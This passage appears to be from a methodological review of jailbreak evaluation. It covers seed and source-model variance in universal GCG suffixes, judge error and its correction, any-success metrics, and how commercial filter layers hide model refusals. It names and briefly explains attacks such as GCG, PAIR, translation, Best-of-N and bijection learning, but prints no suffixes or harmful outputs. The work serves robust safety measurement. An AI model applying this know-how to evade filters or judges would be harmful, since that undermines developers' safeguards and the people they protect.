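The 1,200 suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* vary widely in effectiveness. Most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Each suffix came from a search on a single request, so the spread reflects the choice of request as well as the seed. A search over 25 requests might give more uniform results. The tests were also on the source model, so they don't show how much the suffixes would vary on another target. Ball and colleagues also found large differences between suffixes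 and between requests, mostly on the source models.

Jeong and colleagues tested seeds directly by repeating their experiment on 50 requests with four more seeds, both for ordinary GCG and for SlotGCG, their version with spread-out tokens. They don't name the model in this test, but the figures for the original seed, 42, match their results for Llama 2 7B.

| Seed | GCG, checked by people | GCG, judged by GPT-4 | SlotGCG, checked by people |
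|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 76% | 82% |
| 1 | 46% | 78% | 70% |
| 2 | 68% | 82% | 86% |
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 84% |
| 42 (original) | 52% | 66% | 82% |

The paper describes these results as broadly consistent with those in its main text. SlotGCG beats GCG with every seed, but its lead ranges from 18 to 38 points, so one single-seed paper could have reported twice the advantage of another. The seed also changes how strict the judge appears. GPT-4's judgments gave a success rate 32 points higher than human judgments did with seeds 0 and 1, but only 12 points higher with seed 3.

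The attack in this check made a new suffix for every request, so each seed's percentage is an average over 50 separate searches, and lucky and unlucky searches largely cancel out. A universal suffix comes from only one search per seed, so nothing cancels out, and this check can't show whether such suffixes are stable. If the 50 searches were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation between seeds of at most 7.0 points when people judged the GCG attacks, and at most 6.1 when GPT-4 did. The observed standard deviations were 10.3 and 5.9 points. The 10.3 is above what chance would produce, but the difference isn't significant with five seeds (p is about 0.07). The check also attacked the model directly, so it doesn't show how transfer rates on GPT-3.5 or Gemini would change with another seed.

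Xiao and colleagues come closer to the right experiment. They optimised universal suffixes on Llama 2 7B Chat, tested them on seven other models with 200 HarmBench requests, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. For ordinary GCG, the mean rate was 43.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44.8% on a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively. On the five open targets, the standard deviation was at most 3.8 points. Taken at face value, these results put σs² below about 0.0015, compared with 0.04 in the example, so three suffixes would be plenty.

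The results across seeds are hard to take at face value, partly because they vary less than one would expect even if all suffixes were equally good. With 200 requests and a success rate of 43%, independent successes would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A standard deviation of 0.8 points suggests that mostly the same requests succeeded each time. One possible reason is that the prompt template adds the same plain-English instruction on how to begin the answer, whichever seed produced the optimised text. If that instruction caused much of the success, changing the seed would make little difference. Xiao and colleagues don't report a success rate for the instruction alone.

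The table also contains an outlier, a variant of an improved GCG with a mean of 40.8% on Qwen2 7B and a standard deviation of 30.9 points. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of the three runs must be at least 54 points apart. Such a large effect of the seed is doubtful because it conflicts with another figure in the same table. The average over the seven targets reportedly varied by only 0.6 points between the same three runs. Given the small variation on the other six targets, it should have varied by at least 2.7 points, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. A second table covers suffixes optimised on another source model, but according to its caption, its standard deviations are placeholders to be filled in by hand. Even an accurate standard deviation from three runs is a rough guide, because the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

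Rajput and Subramanyam tested five seeds for SALSA, their suffix generator, on Llama 2 13B and found a success rate of 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. But they counted a request as a success if any of 100 suffixes worked, and a rate so close to 100% has little room to vary. They also kept the trained generator fixed and changed only the random numbers from which it produced suffixes. Retraining the generator could have changed the rate more.

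None of these studies has separately sent a large number of universal suffixes that differ only in their seed to a closed model. That experiment would estimate σs² directly. Until someone runs it, we won't know whether the variance between suffixes is large enough to obscure most of the differences in the published transfer rates or small enough to ignore.

The estimate also varies with the choice of source model, and more seeds can't reduce that variation. Thirty suffixes optimised on one source model all depend on that model's peculiarities, so the standard error of 4.2 points in the example applies only to suffixes from that model. For the same kind of suffix generator, the earlier GPT-4o results ranged from 1% to 22% depending on the models used to produce its training data, which suggests that the choice of source can matter at least as much as the seed.

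### Repeated responses and repeated verdicts

The randomness of the target's answers has a much smaller effect on an average rate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models on the same prompts with five random seeds at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. It found that whether a model refused or complied changed between seeds for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single response agreed with the verdict from several responses 92.5% of the time.

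These changes matter when judging whether a particular request is safe. They mostly cancel out in an average over many requests, since some responses change from refusal to compliance and others from compliance to refusal. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes the reproducibility of the JailbreakBench results, puts the effect of randomness in models queried through an API at no more than 1 to 3 points of ASR. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three responses per prompt, which is sensible for judging individual prompts but would lower the standard error in the example above by less than a tenth of a point.

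Commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were identical 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's were identical only 58.5% of the time. The verdicts would presumably vary less than the text, since two answers can differ in wording and both be refusals. Still, Zou and colleagues' 2023 results for GPT and Claude models may not be exactly repeatable even on the same versions, although they turned randomness off.

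The main experiments in *The Great Pretender* used five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four attacks that rewrite or randomly alter a prompt without using gradients. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. Changing the attack's random seed usually changed the ASR by up to 20 points, and in one case by 50. The seed comparison used only ten prompts, so different outcomes on two of them are enough to produce a 20-point change.

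Randomness in the judge had a larger effect than randomness in the target. Monteuuis and colleagues used two versions of Llama Guard to judge responses repeatedly. When they counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, the attack success rate was 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict. With the judge's temperature at 0, the two rates were identical, so the whole difference came from randomness in the judge. Under the ten-verdict rule, the rate for one attack, Crescendo, was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at a temperature of 0.

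They conclude that a single verdict inflates the success rate, but whether it does depends on what one wants to measure. A judge that calls a response harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A single verdict gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge calls responses harmful. Requiring ten in a row is a stricter standard that excludes nearly all borderline responses, including some that a person would call harmful. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes the rate repeatable, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

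Their confidence intervals also treat each combination of prompt and seed as an independent trial. Five attacks on the same prompt share that prompt's difficulty, so the intervals will be too narrow, for the same reason as in the worked example. Monteuuis and colleagues did not test GCG, and they warn that its randomness may behave differently because it optimises a suffix and doesn't rely on sampling from the target.

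### Training the same model again

Researchers can ignore the randomness of a chatbot's training if they only want to know how vulnerable its current version is, because that model is fixed. The randomness becomes a source of error when they generalize, for example by concluding that a certain kind of training makes models robust or that the next version will behave like this one. It also limits how well any open model can stand in for a closed one.

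Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of random seeds by comparing 150 small models of one billion parameters each. They started with 75 published models, three pretrained on each of 25 collections of text. The three models for each collection differed only in the pretraining seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it reads the text. The researchers then made two versions of each model by giving both the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

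Chang and colleagues sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, in which a harmful request comes wrapped in text meant to get around refusals, and collected 20 responses to each. They calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt, then correlated these rates between each pair of models. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they divided each correlation by a measure of how well a model's odd-numbered responses agreed with its even-numbered ones.

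| What differs between the two models | Correlation | A prompt that nearly always breaks one also does so on the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points for one template over another reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining seed and text | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the pretraining run, and changing the text as well adds little. The ordering was the same for all 25 collections of text. The researchers tested smaller models, with 150 and 300 million parameters, on one collection, and these also agreed much less after a new pretraining run. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that had the same text and different pretraining seeds.

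Reusing the same seed made runs only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, initial weights and data order. The three runs correlated with one another at an average of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs on the same text with different seeds. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. So even the developer of a closed model, with all its data and code, could not reliably train a copy with the same weak points.

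A model's training data affects how often it breaks more than it affects which prompts break it. The training text accounted for 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%, although all three figures have wide confidence intervals. Using one model to estimate the average for its kind of training gives a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between the 25 collections of text. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. Three pretraining runs per collection would reduce the standard error to 1.99 points.

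A researcher who wants the success rate for a training method can add the variance between training runs to the earlier formula as σt²/T, where T is the number of models trained with that method. With T = 1 and a σt of 3.44 points, the standard error for thirty suffixes and a hundred requests rises from 4.2 to 5.4 points. The true increase would probably be larger, because this term leaves out the fact that some suffixes work better on some training runs than on others. Comparisons between source models have the same uncertainty, since the finding that Llama 3 8B produced more transferable suffixes than Vicuna 13B is based on one training run of each.

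The study has some weaknesses as a guide to commercial models. Its largest models have a billion parameters, and it counted any response that the judge didn't label a refusal, whether or not the response was harmful. The judge missed many refusals, and a check of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The main pattern held when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves. Models that shared a pretraining run still agreed more closely than models that did not. The difference was 0.156 by the researchers' labels before any correction for noise, compared with 0.203 by the judge's.

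More importantly for transferred attacks, Chang and colleagues tested existing jailbreak prompts, not optimised suffixes. A template that people wrote to work on many chatbots may rely on weaknesses that most models share. GCG tailors a suffix to the gradients of particular source models, so the suffix's success could depend more on accidents of their training. But the few suffixes that do transfer may be the ones that exploit shared weaknesses, and they might carry over between training runs as well as templates do.

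If the result holds for suffixes, it limits how much an outsider can gain by choosing a source model that resembles the target. Two models with the same architecture, training text and safety training correlated at only 0.811. An open stand-in for a closed model usually differs in all three, so its weak points are likely to be a poorer guide to the closed model's. The correlation could even fall below the 0.779 found for models trained on different text, because those models still shared their architecture and safety training. The pairs that correlated at 0.984 differed only in the order of their safety examples. A company building a product on an open model would normally use its own examples and methods, so the open model may be a worse stand-in for the product than that figure suggests.

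A stand-in can still be useful for finding attacks that work. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on a second model trained on the same text with a different pretraining seed. These prompts broke the second model 93% as often as the first, and they broke a model trained on different text 92% as often. Strong templates therefore remained strong on average, even though their ranking changed. This favours sending many attacks from a stand-in over sending only the best one, which may rank first because of the stand-in's particular training run. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models, so researchers could optimise suffixes on one and test how many still work on another that differs only in pretraining seed.

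## How do scoring rules change the success rate?

After collecting a target model's responses, a researcher has to decide which ones count as harmful and how to combine those judgments into one success rate. These choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points for the same set of responses.

### Phrase lists, classifiers, rubrics and people

The simplest judge is a list of phrases that models use when they refuse. An attack counts as successful if the response contains none of them, even if the response doesn't answer the request. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. With a graded rubric, a general-purpose language model scores each response against written questions. People can also read the responses, but this is slow and still requires an agreed standard.

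Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a rubric that several later studies use. The judging model says whether the response refuses, then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The instructions also tell the judging model to count a response with no relevant content as a refusal, which a phrase list can't do.

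*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with human labels. Three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts, and the majority vote decided each label. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. The researchers then added 100 harmless exchanges that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Judge | Harmless responses counted as harmful | Harmful responses missed |
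|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Meade and colleagues also used a judge called Llama Guard, so some of the low transfer rates they found may be due to successes the judge missed. However, their version or prompt may have differed from the one that scored 60.9% in this test.

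The design of the judging questions affects the scores even when the same model answers them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods built on one model and found that their agreement with human labels differed substantially. The two methods that agreed most often divided the decision into parts. StrongREJECT separates refusal from the quality of the answer, and JADES breaks the request into smaller criteria and adds up the scores. Methods that used a single overall verdict agreed with human labels less often.

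### Eight attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests for each model. It scored the results with a phrase list, with a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and with Qwen3 30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. Each percentage below is out of 150 combinations of request and model.

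| Attack | Phrase list | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target rephrases the request) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (a story within a story) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
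| Persuasive paraphrases | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example dialogues before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack sent each request in four languages for which models have little training text, then translated the replies into English. It ranks first under the phrase list and last under the rubric. For each of 50 requests, a scoring model picked the most promising reply from Vicuna. The researchers read these 50 replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so it counts as a success under the phrase list.

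The classifier was stricter than the rubric on DeepInception, counting no successes where the rubric counted 56, but more lenient on translation, counting 94 where the rubric counted 4. Some of this disagreement may reflect different standards as well as mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a standard can be precise but useless. For example, a computer could perfectly apply a rule that defines a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

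GCG allows a cleaner comparison of the three judges than translation does, because it produced one response per request, so all three scored the same text. For attacks with several responses, the phrase list counted a success if any response passed and the rubric used the highest score, but the classifier scored only the response that the scoring model had selected. For GCG, 99 responses passed the phrase list and 40 passed the rubric, so at least 59 contained no refusal phrase but failed the rubric.

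The rubric's figures aren't the true rates either. Nobody checked Qwen3's verdicts in the main experiment against independent human labels. Qwen3 also helped to construct two of the attacks, PAIR and the persuasive paraphrases, so its scoring could favour them. The researchers ran the experiment only once, so they don't claim statistical significance. However accurate the rubric is, the 31 bare translations make the 96.0% hard to believe.

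The same paper reports a rough human check from an experiment that sent each unaltered request 100 times to Llama 2. The classifier gave an any-success rate of 80%. A researcher who judged the responses without a written standard estimated about 42%, fairly close to the rubric's 50%.

### Responses that neither refuse nor help

In a suffix attack, GCG's loss covers only the opening of the reply, so the target may begin with the desired sentence and then drift off topic. The suffix also usually reads as nonsense, so the target may ask what the user means, as GPT-4 often did in the 2023 study. A phrase list would count many such replies as successes.

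Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to reduce its capabilities. This leads to what they call empty successes, where the model complies but gives a poor answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied these errors using 6,642 human labels, covering plain requests, GCG and three other attacks on four open models. An automatic StrongREJECT judge had marked every response as harmful. The paper reports that people labelled 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, but it swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. It also says that higher human harmfulness ratings were rarer, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the apparent successes in this sample were real.

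The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these responses and found their accuracy close to chance. One measure was the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one; guessing would give 0.5. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, this probability for a judge called JailJudge was 0.64 for GCG and 0.48 for a variant of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search.

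The paper concludes that judges are barely better than a coin flip in adversarial tests, which goes further than the sample allows. Every response in the sample had already been counted as a success by one judge, correctly or not, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. The finding still applies to the responses that a judge would count as successes, which matter most for a success rate. The paper's standard for human labels was also fairly lenient. An attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the instructions or code wouldn't work, so a standard based on usefulness would have left fewer real successes.

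### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Let f be the share of harmless responses that the judge counts as harmful, and m the share of harmful responses that it misses. Then

observed rate = (1 − m) × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

which rearranges to

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

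*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning that f and m add up to less than 1.

Suppose a target gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 are harmful, and the judge has a false positive rate f of 5% and a miss rate m of 10%. The judge catches 18 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%, and 73% of the counted successes are false. The correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below 33% and understates any above it, so it understates the difference between a resistant target and a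 vulnerable one.

Researchers have to estimate f and m from a sample of responses that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected success rate. With 100 harmless and 100 harmful labelled responses, the corrected 2% in this example would have a standard error of 2.7 points, mostly from uncertainty about f. Labelling 2,000 harmless responses would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty.

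The labelled sample has to resemble the responses under test, as a result from JailbreakBench shows. Chao and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on Vicuna, one per request, and sent them to two closed models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the measured success rate was 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. Correcting for the judge's error rates in the table above changes 47% to 43%, but changes 4% to −9%. The judge evidently flagged fewer than 11.6% of GPT-4's harmless responses, because flagging that many would alone have produced a rate above 4%. GPT-4 probably gave mostly plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the borderline cases in the validation set.

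Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as J = 1 − f − m. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. Fiedler's real-data test used exam questions, not harmful requests. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave an apparently confident result in favour of the wrong model.

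Judge errors could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a garbled suffix has a true success rate of 10% and a readable prompt has 15%. If the judge misses 10% of harmful responses to both, but wrongly flags 20% of harmless responses to the suffix and 2% of those to the prompt, the observed rates are 27% and 15%. Correcting both rates with a single value of f would not restore the true order.

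A simpler correction, used in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the example with 1,000 responses, precision is 18 out of 67, and the corrected rate is 1.8%. This is slightly below 2% because it ignores the two harmful responses that the judge missed. When few attacks succeed, people can read every flagged response, only 67 in this example, and get the same 1.8% without estimating f. Xu and colleagues did something similar for TAO-Attack.

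### Average success and any success

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) defines two ways to summarise several responses to one prompt. A jailbreak's strength is the average judge score, and its success is the highest score. If one response in ten scores 1 and the others score 0, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1.

The same choice arises with several suffixes. Suppose each of four suffixes succeeds on 30% of requests. Their average rate is 30%, but their any-success rate depends on how much the successes overlap. If all four work on exactly the same requests, it is also 30%. If their successes are independent, it is

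1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

Real requests usually fall between these extremes because some are harder than others. If half the requests always fail and each suffix has a 60% chance of succeeding on the rest, the average success rate is again 30%. Four independent attempts per request then give an any-success rate of 49%.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of four strings worked, which gave a success rate of 46.9% on GPT-4. The three strings with published rates succeeded on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. Those three alone would have reached 65% if their successes had been independent, so they must often have worked on the same requests.

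For PaLM-2, one harmful response out of eight was enough to count as a success, so the four strings gave each request up to 32 chances. If every response had a 1% chance of being harmful, 27.5% of requests would have counted as successes.

Judging errors accumulate in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. With 50 responses per request and independent errors, it would produce an any-success rate of 39.5% for a target that never gave a harmful answer. So measuring the judge's accuracy on single responses isn't enough to validate an any-success rate.

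This problem especially affects Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. The paper suggests collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This gives more confidence that at least one is harmful, but requiring several would exclude requests that the target answers harmfully only rarely.

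The number of attempts can also change which attack scores higher. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* first tested Vicuna with one response per request for DeepInception and up to 25 for rewriting. Under the rubric, DeepInception scored 32% and rewriting 64%. With up to five responses each, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

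### Choosing the best suffix

Reporting only the best of several suffixes introduces a different bias. If 50 suffixes all have a true success rate of 20% and are tested on the same 50 requests, some will do better than others by luck. The highest observed rate will average about 33% if the results are independent.

Researchers can remove this bias by picking the winner on one set of requests and reporting its success rate on a separate, held-out set. In the example, the winner would average 20% on the new requests. Huang and colleagues followed this procedure for IRIS.

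For each target, the 2023 study reported the better of two Vicuna suffixes, chosen on the test requests themselves. With 388 requests and only two suffixes, luck in that choice would add no more than about 1.4 points to a rate near 34%. Real differences between the suffixes could add more. If seeds varied as much as in the earlier invented example, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the better of two suffixes would score about 11 points above the average suffix. Held-out requests would give a fair estimate for the chosen suffix, but would still overstate the success rate of a typical run of the search, because the chosen suffix really is better.

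An attack can also overfit to a judge. JailbreakBench does not allow submitters to use its judge while developing attacks, and its organisers reserve the right to flag entries with many false positives. Guarding against this overfitting requires a different judge or a human check. Held-out requests don't help, because an attack that exploits a flaw in the judge may exploit it on new requests too.

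### Should researchers publish every setting?

In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed that papers report results for every attack setting they test. (This is a separate paper from the MLCommons benchmark.) They would add two summary figures. Union coverage is the any-success rate over all the tested settings, and the variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average:

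VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means every setting works equally well, and a value near 1 means the best setting succeeds far more often than most others. The researchers tested PAIR with nine combinations of prompt template and number of revisions, and bijection learning with 36 combinations of settings. Bijection learning teaches the target a letter-substitution code and sends the request in that code.

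| Attack and target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Both summaries depend heavily on which settings the researcher includes. The best setting for bijection learning on Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't encoded. The six settings that did this averaged 65.7%, with a VSM of only 0.19 among them. Most of the other settings scored at or near zero, perhaps because a small model couldn't decode the requests. Adding more unworkable settings would raise the VSM further without adding information about the target. VSM is also undefined when every setting fails, which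 is common for transferred suffixes on newer closed models.

Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds, rises with the number of attempts. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between union coverage and the best single setting's success rate as evidence that different settings succeed on different requests. But on Mistral, PAIR's three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests with one revision each. Three independent attempts at those rates would cover 48.9% of requests, and the observed union was 48%. Repeating the best template three times might have done as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

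They also consider the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because it describes what an attacker can do. They agree that it describes the strongest single setting, but reply that it does not show how many more requests an attacker could succeed on by trying several settings. That is a good reason for a defender to want both figures.

Bijection learning needed 3,600 responses per model, and Maple and colleagues left out closed models because paying for that many queries would have been expensive. GCG would cost more, since each new suffix length, step limit or seed requires another slow search. Testing the suffixes from 36 settings on 388 requests would then require about 14,000 responses from each target.

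Maple and colleagues ask researchers to report in full only the settings they ran. This takes little extra work, because anyone who reports the best of several settings has already tested the others. For transferred suffixes, the most useful report would be a table of verdicts for every suffix, request and response that leaves out the suffixes and the harmful text. Readers could then calculate the average, best and any-success rates and see how much the successes overlap.

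## Can an outsider tell the model's refusals from the defences around it?

A perfect judge could tell that an attack failed, but not whether the model refused or the defence stack stopped it. Since 2025, developers have described the layers of their defence stacks in some detail, mostly to help customers whose legitimate requests trigger them.

### The layers around a commercial model

OpenAI's defences against cyber abuse combine refusals trained into the model, classifiers that watch the system, and later detection and disruption of misuse, according to *Path to Astra*, its September 2026 post about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release. With the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, so the boundary between a model and its filters isn't always sharp.

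A request to a chatbot app reaches the model together with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one. Anthropic's periodic updates to this prompt don't apply to the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. The company publishes one version of the current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A researcher who has read that version may still be testing a chat that uses a different one.

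Filters can act before the reply starts or while the model is writing it. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and sometimes delays a reply until further checks are complete. If a check fails, the user receives no text. Similar checks operate in ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop Claude partway through a reply.

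Some systems send the request to a different model. OpenAI warns Codex users in *Cyber Safety* that it may reroute requests to GPT-5.2 if its detection systems mistake legitimate security work for misuse. Anthropic lets API customers arrange for another Claude model to retry a refused request. A researcher who doesn't notice the switch will attribute the result to the wrong model.

Other defences depend on the account. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access. For OpenAI's cyber models, *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access. This can affect one end user, or everyone in the organisation if it hasn't given its users separate identifiers. Organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain also face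 extra checks on individual requests.

A developer can also patch the system against a particular attack by training the model to refuse it or adjusting a filter to detect it. The developer has little reason to tell attackers about the change.

The same model can have different defences in different products. OpenAI states that the cyber safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests that companies building on the API might add their own filters, so one company's app may be better protected than another's. For approved cybersecurity work, the same model name can refer to different models depending on the account's access. So two researchers who test the same model name on the same day may be testing different systems.

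### Three systems with the same success rate

Let a be the probability that an attack passes every check before the model, c the probability that the model then complies harmfully, and b the probability that the harmful answer passes every check after that. The probability of harmful compliance defined earlier, q(s,p), is then

q = a × c × b

The effect of the system prompt is part of c, because the model reads that prompt along with the request. If the system sometimes switches models, c is an average over them. An outsider who counts only harmful answers learns the product of the three probabilities but not their individual values.

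The table shows three invented systems, each of which receives 1,000 harmful requests with a suffix.

| System | a | c | b | Blocked before the model | Refused by the model | Blocked after the model | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Input filter | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1 | 960 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Input and output filters | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 600 | 200 | 180 | 20 |

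All three models have an attack success rate of 2%, but the two behind filters comply with half of the requests that reach them, 25 times the rate of the unfiltered model. Sending more requests would only make the 2% estimate more precise. Since neither a nor b can exceed 1, c must be at least 2%, but it could be as high as 100%.

Subtracting the success rate without a suffix doesn't solve the problem, because a suffix can change both the share of requests that reach the model (a) and the share of those that the model complies with (c). Suppose a system lets every plain request through to the model, which complies with 1% of them. A suffix raises c to 50%, but an input filter detects the garbled text and lets through only 2% of the requests that contain it. The success rate is still 1%, so ΔASR is zero, although the suffix has made the model 50 times as likely to comply.

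Researchers don't always report the same quantity for a filtered system. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if it passes both the input and output filters and produces a harmful answer, which is the full product. It notes that earlier research largely overlooked the filters. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) use "residual risk" for b alone, the chance that a harmful answer gets past the filter. In the table, b is ten times higher for the system with only an input filter than for the system with two filters, yet both systems give the same number of harmful answers.

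### Counting the blocks from inside

An operator can count how many requests each part of the system stopped. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, with a classifier called Jev as the filter. They saved one answer from the model to each of 970 plain requests, 720 of them labelled harmful, along with Jev's scores, so that they could work out what each arrangement of filters would have done with the same answers. In the selective arrangement, Jev also checked the answers to requests with middling scores.

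| Outcome for the 720 harmful requests | No filter | Input filter | Input filter and selective output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked before the model | 0 | 698 | 661 |
| Refused by the model | 193 | 5 | 12 |
| Blocked after the model | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Answered | 527 (73.2%) | 17 (2.4%) | 40 (5.6%) |

The arrangement with only an input filter is a real case much like the invented one. Only 22 of the 720 requests reached the model (a is 3.1%), and it answered 17 of them (c is 77%). An outsider would see that the system answered 2.4% of harmful requests and might credit the model's refusal training, although the model refused only five requests.

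With selective output checks, 59 requests reached the model and it answered 47, or 80%, compared with 73% of all 720 requests. The requests that get past a filter aren't a random sample, so someone who knew c still wouldn't know exactly how often the model would comply without a filter. The gap is small here, but it could be large if a filter mostly blocks requests the model would have refused anyway.

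Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any non-empty reply as an answer if it contained none of 14 refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful requests and found that six were safe, which suggests that the model's true rate of harmful answers was closer to 62%. The requests had no suffix, so the study shows how filters hide a model's behaviour but doesn't measure how well this filter stops suffix attacks.

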